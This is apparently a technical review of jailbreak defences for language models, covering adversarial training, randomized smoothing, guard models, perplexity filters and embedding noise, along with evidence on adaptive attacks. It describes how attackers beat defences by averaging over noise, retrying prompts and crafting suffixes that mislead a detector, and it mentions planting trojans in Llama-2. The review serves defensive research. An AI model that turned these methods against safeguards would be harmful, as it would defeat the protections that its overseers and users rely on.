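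In *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications*, Moon, Joty and colleagues (2023) trained BERT with FreeLB three times on IMDb film reviews and attacked it with TextFooler, which swaps words for synonyms. Robust accuracy ranged from 0.5% to 10.5% and averaged 4.1%, compared with 5.9% for a model without a defence. With RoBERTa, the average was 9.2%, compared with 0.5% undefended. FreeLB can evidently help against real text attacks, but its benefit varies widely between training runs.

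Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) made the most direct comparison between random and adversarial perturbations in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*. Latent adversarial training perturbs a hidden layer instead of the input. The idea is that hidden states represent concepts more compactly than text does, so adversarial perturbations there may provoke failures that no known prompt triggers. They compared this method with adversarial training on the embeddings and with random perturbations of the hidden layer, equal in length to the adversarial ones.

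One of their tasks was to recognise text that describes people being injured, and the test included misleading examples written by humans. No method was best throughout, but latent adversarial training gave the best results at settings that balanced ordinary accuracy with robustness. It improved the area under the trade-off curve by only 1.1% more than embedding-space training did. In a second experiment, they planted trojans (trigger words that set off a particular unwanted output) in Llama-2-7B-Chat, then fine-tuned the model on clean text with each kind of perturbation. All three methods, including random noise, sometimes made the trojans more entrenched.

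Comparing perturbations of equal length puts random noise at a disadvantage, because most of a random vector points in directions that hardly affect the model (the √n gap). Larger random noise might have done better. Casper and colleagues also did not test jailbreaks.

### Adversarial training against jailbreaks

Researchers have since applied embedding-space adversarial training to chat models, under the name continuous adversarial training. The algorithm takes a harmful request, searches for a perturbation of its embeddings that makes the model comply, and trains the model to refuse despite the perturbation. The training data also includes ordinary requests so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything.

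It isn't obvious why this should work, since the model trains on vectors that match no token and is then attacked with real tokens. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* offers an explanation for a simplified setting in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt. It proves a bound on the model's error under attacks in the original input space, and the bound falls as the radius of the embedding perturbations used in training grows. This result supports training with large perturbations but is less informative about how much utility a real chat model would lose.

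Perturbations confined to a ball around the original embeddings don't cover a completely reworded request, so *MixAT* (2025) trains on text attacks as well as embedding perturbations. It reports that this mixture gives considerably more robust models, and that methods relying only on continuous perturbations, or on a limited set of slow text attacks, generalise less well. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), training with the mixture takes about as long as the purely continuous methods.

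The 2026 paper's method, WARDEN, leaves the embedding attack unchanged but gives difficult examples more weight in training. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a request that the model nearly complies with can have little effect if the model easily refuses many others. If three attacked requests have losses of 0.2, 0.3 and 2.5, their average is 1.0. Weights of 10%, 10% and 80% would raise the training loss to 2.05, with nearly all of it coming from the third request. These weights are invented for illustration, whereas WARDEN derives its weights from a limit on how far they may depart from equal weights.

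Other methods change what the adversary may perturb. *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) optimises adversarial token embeddings placed alongside a malicious query. This is closer to a suffix attack than perturbing the query's own words would be. The training loss rewards both a safe reply and a preference for it over an affirmative one. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) works on hidden states. It suppresses the features that normally lead to a refusal, as a successful jailbreak might, and trains the model to refuse anyway. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes a targeted version of latent training, which aims the perturbation at a particular harmful behaviour instead of just raising the loss.

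No published study seems to compare any of these methods with random embedding noise as a defence against jailbreaks. Such a comparison would fine-tune copies of the same model on the same refusals, with random noise in one copy and searched perturbations in another, and attack both. It should also let the random noise have a much larger norm than the searched perturbation. The theory of random and worst-case changes, and the older image experiments, make it likely that searched perturbations would protect the model better. Random noise would still need only one pass per training step, whereas FreeLB with three gradient steps took 2.8 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning in timings by Moon and colleagues.

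### RSMI adds masks and a second vote

RSMI (Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference), which Moon and colleagues proposed in 2023, combines random noise with an adversarial perturbation in one classifier. During training, it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each token's embedding. A large gradient means that a small change to that token could alter the answer considerably, which is often true of a word that an attacker has swapped in. RSMI masks the tokens with the largest gradients, so the model has to rely on the surrounding words. It also adds the gradients to the embeddings, which amounts to one step of adversarial training.

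The Gaussian noise enters in the hidden layers, not at the input. For BERT on IMDb, RSMI adds noise with σ = 0.3 to the outputs of four layers and masks three tokens in each review of up to 256 tokens. The noise stays on when the finished model classifies a text:

1. Run the model and take its own prediction as the provisional label, since the true one is unknown. Compute the gradients and mask the most sensitive tokens.
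2. Classify the masked text five times with fresh noise. If the vote is clear enough, return the winning label.
3. Otherwise, make 50 versions of the text, each with a different random choice of masks from among the most sensitive tokens. Classify them all and return the majority label.

A binomial test decides whether the first vote is clear. With the published threshold of 0.98, it appears to require all five runs to agree. A four-to-one vote fails because a fair coin gives at most four heads in five throws with probability 0.97, just below the threshold. If each run independently gives the same label 99% of the time, 95% of texts need only the first vote, but this falls to a third if each run gives that label 80% of the time. The extra computation therefore goes mostly to texts near a decision boundary, where successful attacks tend to end up.

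Moon and colleagues attacked each model on 1,000 test reviews per attack method. TextFooler and PWWS replace words with synonyms but draw them from different sources, and BAE takes its replacements from BERT. These are the results for BERT-base on IMDb.

| Defence | Accuracy without attack | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | Average robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.6% | 5.9% | 0.6% | 27.3% | 11.27% |
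| FreeLB | 92.9% | 10.5% | 14.2% | 45.3% | 23.34% |
| SAFER (random synonyms) | 91.8% | 23.8% | 30.9% | 38.2% | 30.97% |
| Training on attacked texts | 92.6% | 32.0% | 36.6% | 52.1% | 40.23% |
| RSMI without masking | 91.0% | 34.9% | 57.0% | 58.4% | 50.10% |
| RSMI | 92.2% | 56.4% | 58.7% | 80.2% | 65.10% |

RSMI leads by a large margin and loses no accuracy on ordinary reviews. It is also much more stable than FreeLB. Over three training runs, its robust accuracy against TextFooler stayed between 54.8% and 56.4%.

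### How much of this comes from the noise?

The rise from 11.27% to 50.10% comes from training with Gaussian noise, masks and adversarial perturbations together. The row "without masking" removes the masks only when the model classifies a text, not during training. Moon and colleagues did not publish a result for a model trained with Gaussian noise alone, so the noise's separate effect is unknown.

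Masking at inference added another 15 points on average, but the gain varied by attack and dataset. Robust accuracy rose by more than 21 points against TextFooler and BAE but by only 1.7 against PWWS. On AG News, a collection of news articles, masking raised BERT's average by only about four points, from 71.2% to 75.1%.

In a separate test, gradient-guided masking did little by itself. Without noise layers or the two-step vote, attacks still succeeded 81 to 97% of the time, depending on how many tokens were masked. Adding more noise to the full method steadily lowered the attack success rate. With two masked tokens and three noise layers, it fell from 35.3% at σ = 0.2 to 24.2% at σ = 0.4, while accuracy on clean text fell by less than half a percentage point. These results suggest that noise accounts for much of the protection, but they don't show how the full method performs without noise,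 because the lowest setting was σ = 0.2. No test removed the adversarial perturbation either.

The second vote also raised robust accuracy against TextFooler, from 64% with a single vote of five to 74.1% with the two-step procedure. For all the attack results above, Moon and colleagues replaced the final majority vote with an average of the model's scores, because their attacks choose words based on changes in the model's confidence, which a majority vote hides. On IMDb, using the majority vote instead raised robust accuracy against TextFooler from 56.4% to 77.2%. It is sensible to ignore this gain of about 21 points, since it may come more from hiding information from the attacker than from making the classifier more robust.

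Moon and colleagues report that RSMI takes 3.5 times as long as an ordinary model to classify texts. They attribute the delay to computing the gradients, and they list the version without masks as no slower than the ordinary model. Voting over five or 55 runs must take more computation than a single run, so the runs were presumably done in parallel or left out of the timing.

### The multi-layer bound has an error

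RSMI comes with a theorem meant to show that noise in several layers gives a larger certified radius than noise in one. For noise levels σ₁ to σ_L, the printed radius is

R = (1/(2σ₁))·∏(1 + σ_l²)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where the product runs over layers 2 to L. With a single noisy layer, this should reduce to the formula of Cohen and colleagues, which has σ/2 in front. Instead it has 1/(2σ₁), so the radius would grow as the noise shrinks and become infinite with no noise at all. For two classes, σ₁ = 0.3 and p_A = 0.99, the standard formula gives a radius of 0.70 and the printed one gives 7.75.

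The appendix derives the same expression, so the error isn't a misprint in the main text. The proof handles σ = 1 correctly but then rescales the input in the wrong direction. As a result, it gives σ as the most that Φ⁻¹ of the smoothed output can change per unit of input, when the correct limit is 1/σ.

Moving σ₁ to the numerator would not fully repair the theorem. The factors (1 + σ_l²) come from a lemma that treats each layer as if it had the shape of a normal distribution, which becomes flatter when averaged over Gaussian noise. Layers don't generally have that shape. If a layer only multiplies its input by a matrix W, the average of W(x + δ) over zero-mean noise δ is Wx, the same as without noise. The noise does not make such a layer smoother, so the extra factor is not justified.

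A weaker guarantee still holds if one treats everything after the first noisy layer, including later noise, as part of the base classifier and applies the theorem of Cohen and colleagues at that layer. The radius is then the standard one for σ₁, measured on the hidden vector with the masks held fixed. But an attacker who changes a word may also change which tokens the method masks. Moon and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees an attacked text will lie within the radius, and they treat RSMI's robustness as an empirical result. The error doesn't affect the measured accuracies.

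### Perturbing embeddings to survive harmful fine-tuning

Unlike the attacks discussed so far, which change the prompt, a customer who is allowed to fine-tune a company's model can upload harmful examples that train it to stop refusing. To prevent this, *Vaccine* (2024) perturbs the model's internal vectors during safety training, before any customer data arrives. *Booster* (2025) instead simulates a small harmful training step on the weights, measures how much easier that step makes further harmful training, and adjusts the weights so that such steps have little effect.

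Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, combine the two as VaccineBooster. They call its first component "embedding perturbation", but it differs from embedding noise in both place and direction. It acts on the outputs of the attention layers, not on token embeddings. For each output h, the algorithm computes the gradient g of the safety loss and adds

δ = ρ·g/‖g‖

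so δ always has length ρ and points where the loss rises fastest. There is nothing random about it, and it is present only during safety training. A Gaussian vector of the same length would be a far weaker exercise for the model.

Akram and colleagues safety-trained Llama-2-7B with each method, then fine-tuned it on 500 harmful examples. They measured how often the model still refused and how harmful OpenAI's moderation system rated its answers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

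| Method | Refusals before the attack | Refusals after | Moderation score after (lower is safer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine only | 100% | 30% | 0.411 |
| Booster only | 100% | 50% | 0.401 |
| VaccineBooster | 100% | 20% | 0.315 |
| VaccineBooster, second run | 100%* | 40% | 0.329 |

\* The paper reports that every method in the main comparison refused all prompts before the attack, but it gives no separate figure for the second run.

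The combination produced the least harmful content but kept fewer refusals than Booster alone. With only ten test prompts, the difference is two refusals (20%) against five (50%), which is not statistically significant (p = 0.35). A second run of the combination doubled its number of refusals, which also shows that these counts are unreliable. The moderation scores are somewhat more convincing, because the two runs differ by only 0.014 and both score well below either method alone. Raising ρ from 2 to 4 lowered the score further, to 0.221.

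This study is better designed than many larger ones because it tests each part separately as well as together. Its main omission is a model with neither defence, so the results can't show how much safety any of the methods preserved. The attack data also contained no harmless examples, whereas a real attacker would hide a few harmful examples among many ordinary ones.

### Filters and guard models

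A filter decides whether a prompt should reach the model. The simplest kind uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. If every token in a 20-token request has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Adding a 20-token suffix whose tokens each have a probability of 1/20,000 raises the perplexity of the whole prompt to about 630, so a threshold of a few hundred would catch the suffix.

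Hase and colleagues tested a perplexity filter on the jailbreak prompts they had used for RESTA. It detected all the GCG prompts while rejecting fewer than 1% of the ordinary prompts from AlpacaEval and IFEval. It was useless against PAIR and random search, because any threshold that caught most of the attacks also rejected ordinary prompts at a similar or higher rate. PAIR's prompts are fluent text, so their perplexity is not unusually high.

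A guard model is a language model trained to recognise harmful conversations. Hase and colleagues gave the attack prompts and the undefended models' answers to Llama-Guard-3, an 8-billion-parameter guard model from Meta.

| Attack | Successful jailbreaks flagged | Failed attempts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GCG on Vicuna | 79 of 80 | 10 of 20 |
| PAIR on Vicuna | 55 of 69 | 9 of 13 |
| Random search on Vicuna | 89 of 89 | 8 of 11 |
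| Random search on Llama-2 | 90 of 90 | 9 of 10 |

The guard caught 95% of the successful jailbreaks. Hase and colleagues describe its false-positive rate, between 50% and 90%, as quite high, but the false positives are all attack prompts that failed. Flagging a harmful request that the model refused is hardly a serious mistake. The table contains no harmless requests, so it can't show how often the guard would block an ordinary user, which is the false-alarm rate a company would care about.

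Noise and the perplexity filter largely overlap, because both work best on fragile suffixes. But with the filter in place, a defender can use weaker noise, since the noise no longer has to stop GCG. Lowering σ from 1.0 to 0.4 restored most of the instruction-following that Vicuna had lost under RESTA, but it also raised the success rate of PAIR prompts from under a third to half.

A guard model could make up for some of that. It missed 14 of the 82 PAIR prompts. If its misses were unrelated to RESTA's, the two together would let through about 6% of PAIR prompts at σ = 1.0 and 10% at σ = 0.4, so the milder noise would be the better choice. If every prompt the guard missed also got past RESTA, the combined rate would be 17% at either noise level. The actual rate is probably somewhere in between, since a harmful request convincingly disguised as harmless is likely to get past both. These are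 estimates from separate tests; Hase and colleagues did not run RESTA with either kind of filter.

Noise has two advantages over a filter. It can turn a harmful answer into a refusal before the model has written it, and it doesn't depend on a second model that an attacker could also fool. Hase and colleagues point to the Greedy Coordinate Query attack, which worked both on closed chat models and on the OpenAI moderation system meant to guard them. They therefore propose several layers of defence, with each model made robust in its own right. A defender could also add noise to the guard model, as Delattre and colleagues did when they certified LLaVA-Guard.

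The jailbreak detector by Lin and colleagues combines noise and filtering more closely, because it flags a prompt when adding noise makes the model refuse it. They considered adding the noise to the prompt's text, its embeddings or the hidden states of a middle layer, and found that embeddings worked best.

### Which combinations have been tested properly?

Evaluating a combination of two defences requires at least four measurements: with neither defence, with each one alone, and with both together. All four must use the same attacks and the same test of utility. Few of the combinations have been evaluated this way.

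| Combination | Parts tested apart | Tested together | Main missing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start and gradient search (FreeLB) | Yes, for chat quality | Yes | Jailbreaks |
| Embedding and text attacks in training (MixAT) | Yes | Yes | Random noise as a baseline |
| Noise, masks, adversarial step and two votes (RSMI) | Partly | Yes | Gaussian noise alone |
| Vaccine and Booster | Yes | Yes, on ten prompts | No defence |
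| RESTA and a perplexity filter | Yes | No | Both together |
| RESTA and Llama-Guard-3 | Yes | No | Both together, and harmless requests |
| WARDEN and defences at answering time | WARDEN only | No | Both together |
| VaccineBooster and an output filter | VaccineBooster only | No | Both together |

Of the untested combinations, RESTA with a perplexity filter would be the easiest to test, since the prompts, the noise settings and the filter's scores already exist. Testing RESTA with the guard model would take more work, because RESTA changes the answers the guard judges, so the guard's existing verdicts on the undefended model's answers would no longer apply.

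## Does the protection hold against an attacker who knows about it?

RESTA reduced the success rate of ready-made GCG prompts on Vicuna to 2%, but the search that produced those prompts ran without noise. An attacker who knows about a defence can search for prompts that work despite it. In the one published test of this kind, RESTA kept most of its modest protection against attackers who rephrase requests through a chat interface. There seems to be no published test against an attacker who has the model's weights and searches for suffixes that work despite the noise. Most other kinds of defence have done badly in such tests.

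### Why ready-made attacks are a weak test

*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* distinguishes transfer attacks from adaptive attacks. In a transfer attack, the attacker finds a prompt that works on an undefended model and then tries it on the same model with a defence. In an adaptive attack, the attacker searches for a prompt using the defended model. Hase and colleagues used only transfer attacks and call their results an initial proof of concept.

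A search against an undefended model doesn't select for suffixes that survive noise. Suppose that one in twenty suffixes that work without noise also work with it. A test with one ready-made suffix per request would then give an ASR of 5%. But an attacker who tried 50 different suffixes for the same request would have a 92% chance of finding at least one that worked, assuming the suffixes succeed or fail independently. RESTA's results show that noise breaks the suffixes in the collection, but they don't show whether more robust ones exist.

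In *Towards the Worst-Case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested the same defences against attackers who knew about them and attackers who didn't. They used an improved version of GCG to add 20-token suffixes to 50 harmful requests. The table gives the share of requests for which the attack failed, so higher is better. Without a defence, that share was 0% for both models.

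| Defence | Vicuna-7B, attacker unaware | Vicuna-7B, attacker aware | Llama-2-7B, attacker unaware | Llama-2-7B, attacker aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 98% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| Example refusals in the prompt | 96% | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| Reminder to behave safely | 86% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Protective prefix tuned against attacks | 86% | 0% | 98% | 2% |

These defences are all deterministic, so an attacker who knows the defence can predict exactly what it will do. Chen and colleagues still consider them practical, because real attackers often know little about the system they attack.

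Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *The Attacker Moves Second*, which tested 12 recent defences. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The success rate against Spotlighting, which marks trusted text with special delimiters, rose from as low as 1% to above 95%. None of the 12 defences uses embedding noise or any other random smoothing, so the study is good evidence about how to test a defence but much weaker evidence about how RESTA would do.

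### Can an attacker search through the noise?

According to *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022), many researchers had already tried to defend image classifiers by transforming each picture before classifying it, often at random. Attackers responded with Expectation over Transformation, which searches for a single altered picture that fools the classifier on average over the random transformations. This method bypasses such defences because the average is fixed for a given input and a given type and level of noise, so an attacker can estimate it by drawing the same kind of noise as the defender.

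Noise can protect a model by giving misleading feedback to the attacker's search, or by making previously successful prompts fail on average. An attacker with enough computing power can average out the misleading feedback, but averaging won't make the failed prompts work again. A test has to distinguish these two effects, which RESTA's published results can't do.

Averaging over n noise draws at each step, though, multiplies the attacker's computation by n and reduces the error in the feedback only by a factor of √n. *Defending Against Alignment-Breaking Attacks via Robustly Aligned LLM* (2023) estimates that its defence, which drops random parts of the prompt, makes each step of an attack take about 20 times as much computation. As Nasr and colleagues describe it, GCG takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries for one suffix. A factor of 20 would raise this to about 5 million.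 That would deter many casual attackers, but a suffix that works for many requests would be worth the extra computation. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure if a cluster of GPUs can break it within 24 hours.

*Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models* reports that averaging attacks have been less efficient on text than on images. Embedding noise may resist these attacks less than character noise does, because swapping characters changes the tokens abruptly, whereas adding a random vector to an embedding leaves the gradient usable. The attacker must still end up with real tokens, which is the hard part of GCG with or without noise.

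Drawing new noise for each attempt also lets an attacker resend a prompt until it succeeds. If a prompt gets past the defence 5% of the time, it has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. Taking a vote over ten noisy copies makes the outcome vary less between attempts, which helps against prompts that usually fail, but it can't rule out an occasional success.

### What the attacker has access to

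An attacker with only a chat interface can send prompts and read the replies. Some interfaces also return the probabilities of the output tokens, which give the attacker much better feedback when searching for a prompt that works. The strongest attacker also has the weights and knows how the defence works. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes such an attacker for a different defence, one who knows the model's internal activations and the defence's settings and thresholds but can't change the weights or the defence's calibration data. The defence stays on because the company still runs the model.

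An attacker who runs the model on their own computer can turn off the noise. Vicuna and Llama-2, the models in RESTA's original tests, are free to download, so RESTA can protect them only when someone other than the attacker is running them.

| Attacker's access | Noise when the model answers (RESTA) | Noise during fine-tuning (NEFTune) |
|---|---|---|
| Chat interface | Stays on and gives some protection against rephrasing | Any benefit stays in the weights, but its effect on jailbreaks is untested |
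| Weights as well, but the company runs the model | Stays on, but the attacker can practise on a copy; untested | No randomness to slow the search; untested |
| Attacker runs the model | None | Any benefit remains unless further fine-tuning removes it; untested |

A certified radius holds in the first two cases because it covers every input within the radius, no matter how the attacker found it. It is useless in the third because the attacker can skip the vote. RESTA has no certificate.

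Lin and colleagues tested RESTA adaptively with chat access, letting PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo work directly against the defended models.

| Model and attack | ASR, no defence | ASR with RESTA, ready-made prompts | ASR with RESTA, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B, PAIR | 69% | 30% | 36% |
| Vicuna-13B, AutoDAN-Turbo | 75% | 44% | 48% |
| Llama-2-7B, PAIR | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Llama-2-7B, AutoDAN-Turbo | 31% | 20% | 25% |
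| Qwen2.5-7B, PAIR | 31% | 22% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AutoDAN-Turbo | 60% | 49% | 46% |

Adapting the attack raised the ASR by at most six points, which is encouraging, but the adaptive attacks seem weak. Although the attacking model gets replies from the defended system, nothing in the published description suggests that the researchers redesigned either attack around the noise. On Qwen2.5, AutoDAN-Turbo did slightly worse when it adapted. A capable attacker can always fall back on the ready-made prompts, so this drop must come from chance or a poor search. The test also leaves out suffix attacks, where RESTA had its best results and where an attacker with the weights would have the most to gain.

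Lin and colleagues' detector, which flags a prompt if some added noise makes the model refuse, did better in the same test. PAIR succeeded against it at most 4% of the time and AutoDAN-Turbo at most 33%. The detector begins by moving a token's embedding towards a short list of "anchor" tokens, because about 90% of the successful disruptions on Vicuna and Llama-2 had ended up nearest to one of three tokens. An attacker with the weights could also work out that list and so predict this step. The random search that follows would be harder to anticipate, and the researchers did not test the detector against such an attacker.

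### How robust are random defences in the worst case?

Chen and colleagues also attacked three defences that add random noise to text. Across three models, the attack failed for 82 to 86% of requests when the defence replaced random tokens, 80 to 88% when it masked random tokens, and 62 to 68% with SmoothLLM. It had failed for almost no requests against the non-random defences, which suggests that randomness may help.

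These percentages are only upper limits on robustness. Chen and colleagues call them extremely loose because a 20-token suffix has room for a plain instruction such as "do not answer this question", which can change a safety detector's verdict from harmful to safe. Prompts that defeat the defence should therefore exist, and the attack probably missed them because the randomness disrupted its search.

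They then calculated lower limits that hold against any attack. They used a language model as a safety detector and ran it on many noisy copies of each harmful request. Its instructions made it cautious enough about flagging that it flagged no ordinary requests in their tests. With GPT-4o and random token replacement, the guarantee covered an average of 2.02 changed tokens, close to the maximum of about 2.12 that they estimate for these short requests. There is a maximum because changing "bomb" to "cake" makes a request harmless, and no detector should flag it afterwards.

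When the noise affected a quarter of the tokens, the guarantee covered added suffixes of 6.41 tokens on average with random replacement and 6.57 with masking. These figures are for Llama-3-8B in the detailed results, although the abstract gives 6.41 for GPT-4o. Masking half the tokens raised the average to 12.35, but the attack uses 20, so the guarantee does not cover a typical suffix of that length. The only evidence of robustness to such a suffix is that one search failed.

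The experiments did not test embedding noise as a defence. Gaussian noise appears only in the theory, where the method gives the same radius as the theorem of Cohen and colleagues. The experiments still suggest that if GCG fails against RESTA in a future test, the noise may have disrupted the search without removing the prompts that would succeed.

Random text noise strengthened one attack that fills the prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests. The attack failed against undefended Vicuna-7B 66% of the time, but only 16% of the time when the defence replaced random tokens and a second model repaired the text. Chen and colleagues suspect that the repair made the harmful request less obvious.

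### An audit with rephrased requests

*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, August 2026) tested six defences against jailbreaks written in ordinary, fluent language, such as role-play and invented scenarios. It ran 100 prompts from more than 40 public sources on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Embedding noise was not among the defences, and the attacks were not adaptive, because nobody had tuned the prompts to any of the defences.

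| Defence | Mean ASR | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.33% | 24% | 56% |
| SmoothLLM (random characters) | 15.17% | 38% | 49% |
| Erase-and-Check (deletes the end of the prompt) | 13.16% | 20% | 43% |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing (masks words and refills them) | 10.66% | 36% | 28% |
| Semantic Smoothing (rewrites the prompt) | 16.00% | 32% | 62.5% |
| Perplexity filter | 11.53% | 11% | 52% |

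The sixth defence monitors whole conversations, so the researchers tested it on attacks spread over four messages. These attacks succeeded 42.1% of the time, and the monitor missed 88% of the successful ones. The researchers did not report how often the same attacks succeed without a monitor.

The other four models refused every prompt without any defence, so the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of defence. Pratap and colleagues attribute the poor results to the defences' assumptions. SmoothLLM, for example, relies on the attack string failing when its characters are changed, but a role-play prompt works through its meaning.

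They also conclude that defences can make models less safe, but the evidence is weak. The largest increase, from 24% to 38% for Phi-4 under SmoothLLM, has a p-value of about 0.03. Among 30 comparisons, one result like that would be unsurprising even if no defence had any effect. Gemma's ASR also rose from 0% to 5% under the perplexity filter, which can only block prompts, and this suggests how much the measurements vary by chance. Differences of two or three points between the averages therefore mean very little. It is safer to conclude that none of the defences helped consistently.

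The same reasoning should apply to embedding noise, which is supposed to preserve meaning. But RESTA substantially reduced PAIR's success on Vicuna, so fluent prompts can also be somewhat fragile. Running RESTA on the audit's prompts would show whether this holds for newer models. Four of the models already refused everything, so noise could only leave their results unchanged or make them worse.

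### The disrupt-and-rectify defence

*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, May 2026) extends SmoothLLM. Its defence works on text rather than embeddings. It randomly changes characters or words in several copies of the prompt, then repairs each copy, for example by paraphrasing it or correcting its spelling, so that the model receives normal text. The model answers each repaired copy, and the defence refuses the request if at least half of the answers are refusals.

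The guarantee concerns the vote. Let α be the probability that the model refuses a single repaired copy, and N the number of copies. The defence refuses with a probability of at least 1 − ε if

α ≥ ½ + √(ln(1/ε)/(2N))

For ten copies and a 95% chance of refusal, the formula requires α to be at least 0.89. This bound is quite loose, although the paper calls it tight. An exact calculation for ten independent copies shows that α = 0.70 is enough. With two copies, a setting the paper recommends for speed, the formula would require α to exceed 1, so it gives no guarantee.

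A more serious limitation is that α depends on the prompt, which the attacker chooses. If the attacker finds a prompt with an α of 0.30, the ten-copy vote refuses only 15% of the time. The theorem covers only prompts that the model already tends to refuse after repair, whereas a certified radius covers every prompt within some distance of the original.

To close this gap, the paper assumes that α(q) ≥ α(0) + Lq, where q is the share of the text that the defence disrupts and L is a Lipschitz constant. But a Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function can change, so it gives a maximum for α(q), not the minimum that the argument needs. The result therefore depends on more disruption reliably producing more refusals, and an attacker would try to prevent that.

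The measured results are better than the theory. They come from the version that uses a small trained network to choose how to repair each prompt.

| Model | PAIR, no defence | PAIR, ready-made prompts | PAIR, adaptive | SmoothLLM, adaptive PAIR | Instructions followed, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 98% | 20% | 22% | 60% | 38.1%, 36.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 12% | 2% | 2% | 8% | 36.6%, 33.6% |
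| Qwen2.5-7B | 32% | 10% | 12% | 28% | 61.6%, 58.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 56% | 12% | 16% | 40% | 63.2%, 61.2% |

The defence reduced the success rate of ready-made GCG prompts to 0–1% on the three open models, with little loss of utility. Ready-made AutoDAN-Turbo prompts still succeeded 38% of the time on Vicuna and Qwen2.5. Using ten copies increased the response time from 0.7 to 7.7 seconds.

PAIR is the only adaptive attack in the paper by Lin and colleagues. They explain that GCG can't calculate gradients through their defence because it isn't differentiable. That rules out one type of search, but Nasr and colleagues broke most of the 12 defences they tested with reinforcement learning and evolutionary search, neither of which needs gradients through the defence. Disrupt-and-rectify smoothing is promising against moderately capable attackers, but "guaranteed" is too strong a word for it.

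### What a convincing test of embedding noise would contain

A test of RESTA could follow the strongest published practice and add a few checks that matter for random defences:

1. The attacker knows the weights, σ, the shape of the noise, the number of copies and the 20-token limit, but can't change them or predict the random draws.
2. At least one attack aims for success on average over the noise. The testers increase the number of draws per step until the ASR stops rising.
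3. Other attacks rephrase the request, and some come from people. In a subset of the tests by Nasr and colleagues, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human participants collectively succeeded every time.
4. Each attack also runs with σ set to zero. If it fails there too, its failure against the noise is uninformative. An adaptive attack that does worse than ready-made prompts needs fixing.
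5. The testers report success both for a single attempt and for, say, 20 attempts with fresh noise.
6. People check a sample of the replies, since automated judges make mistakes that an attack can exploit.
7. The noise settings stay fixed throughout, and the testers measure utility at those same settings.

The second item would best show whether the noise protects the model or only confuses the attacker's search. Suppose the ASR is 10% when the attacker uses one noise draw per step. If it is still near 10% with 100 draws, the noise has probably removed most of the prompts this attack can find. If it rises to 80%, the noise was mainly making the search take more computation.
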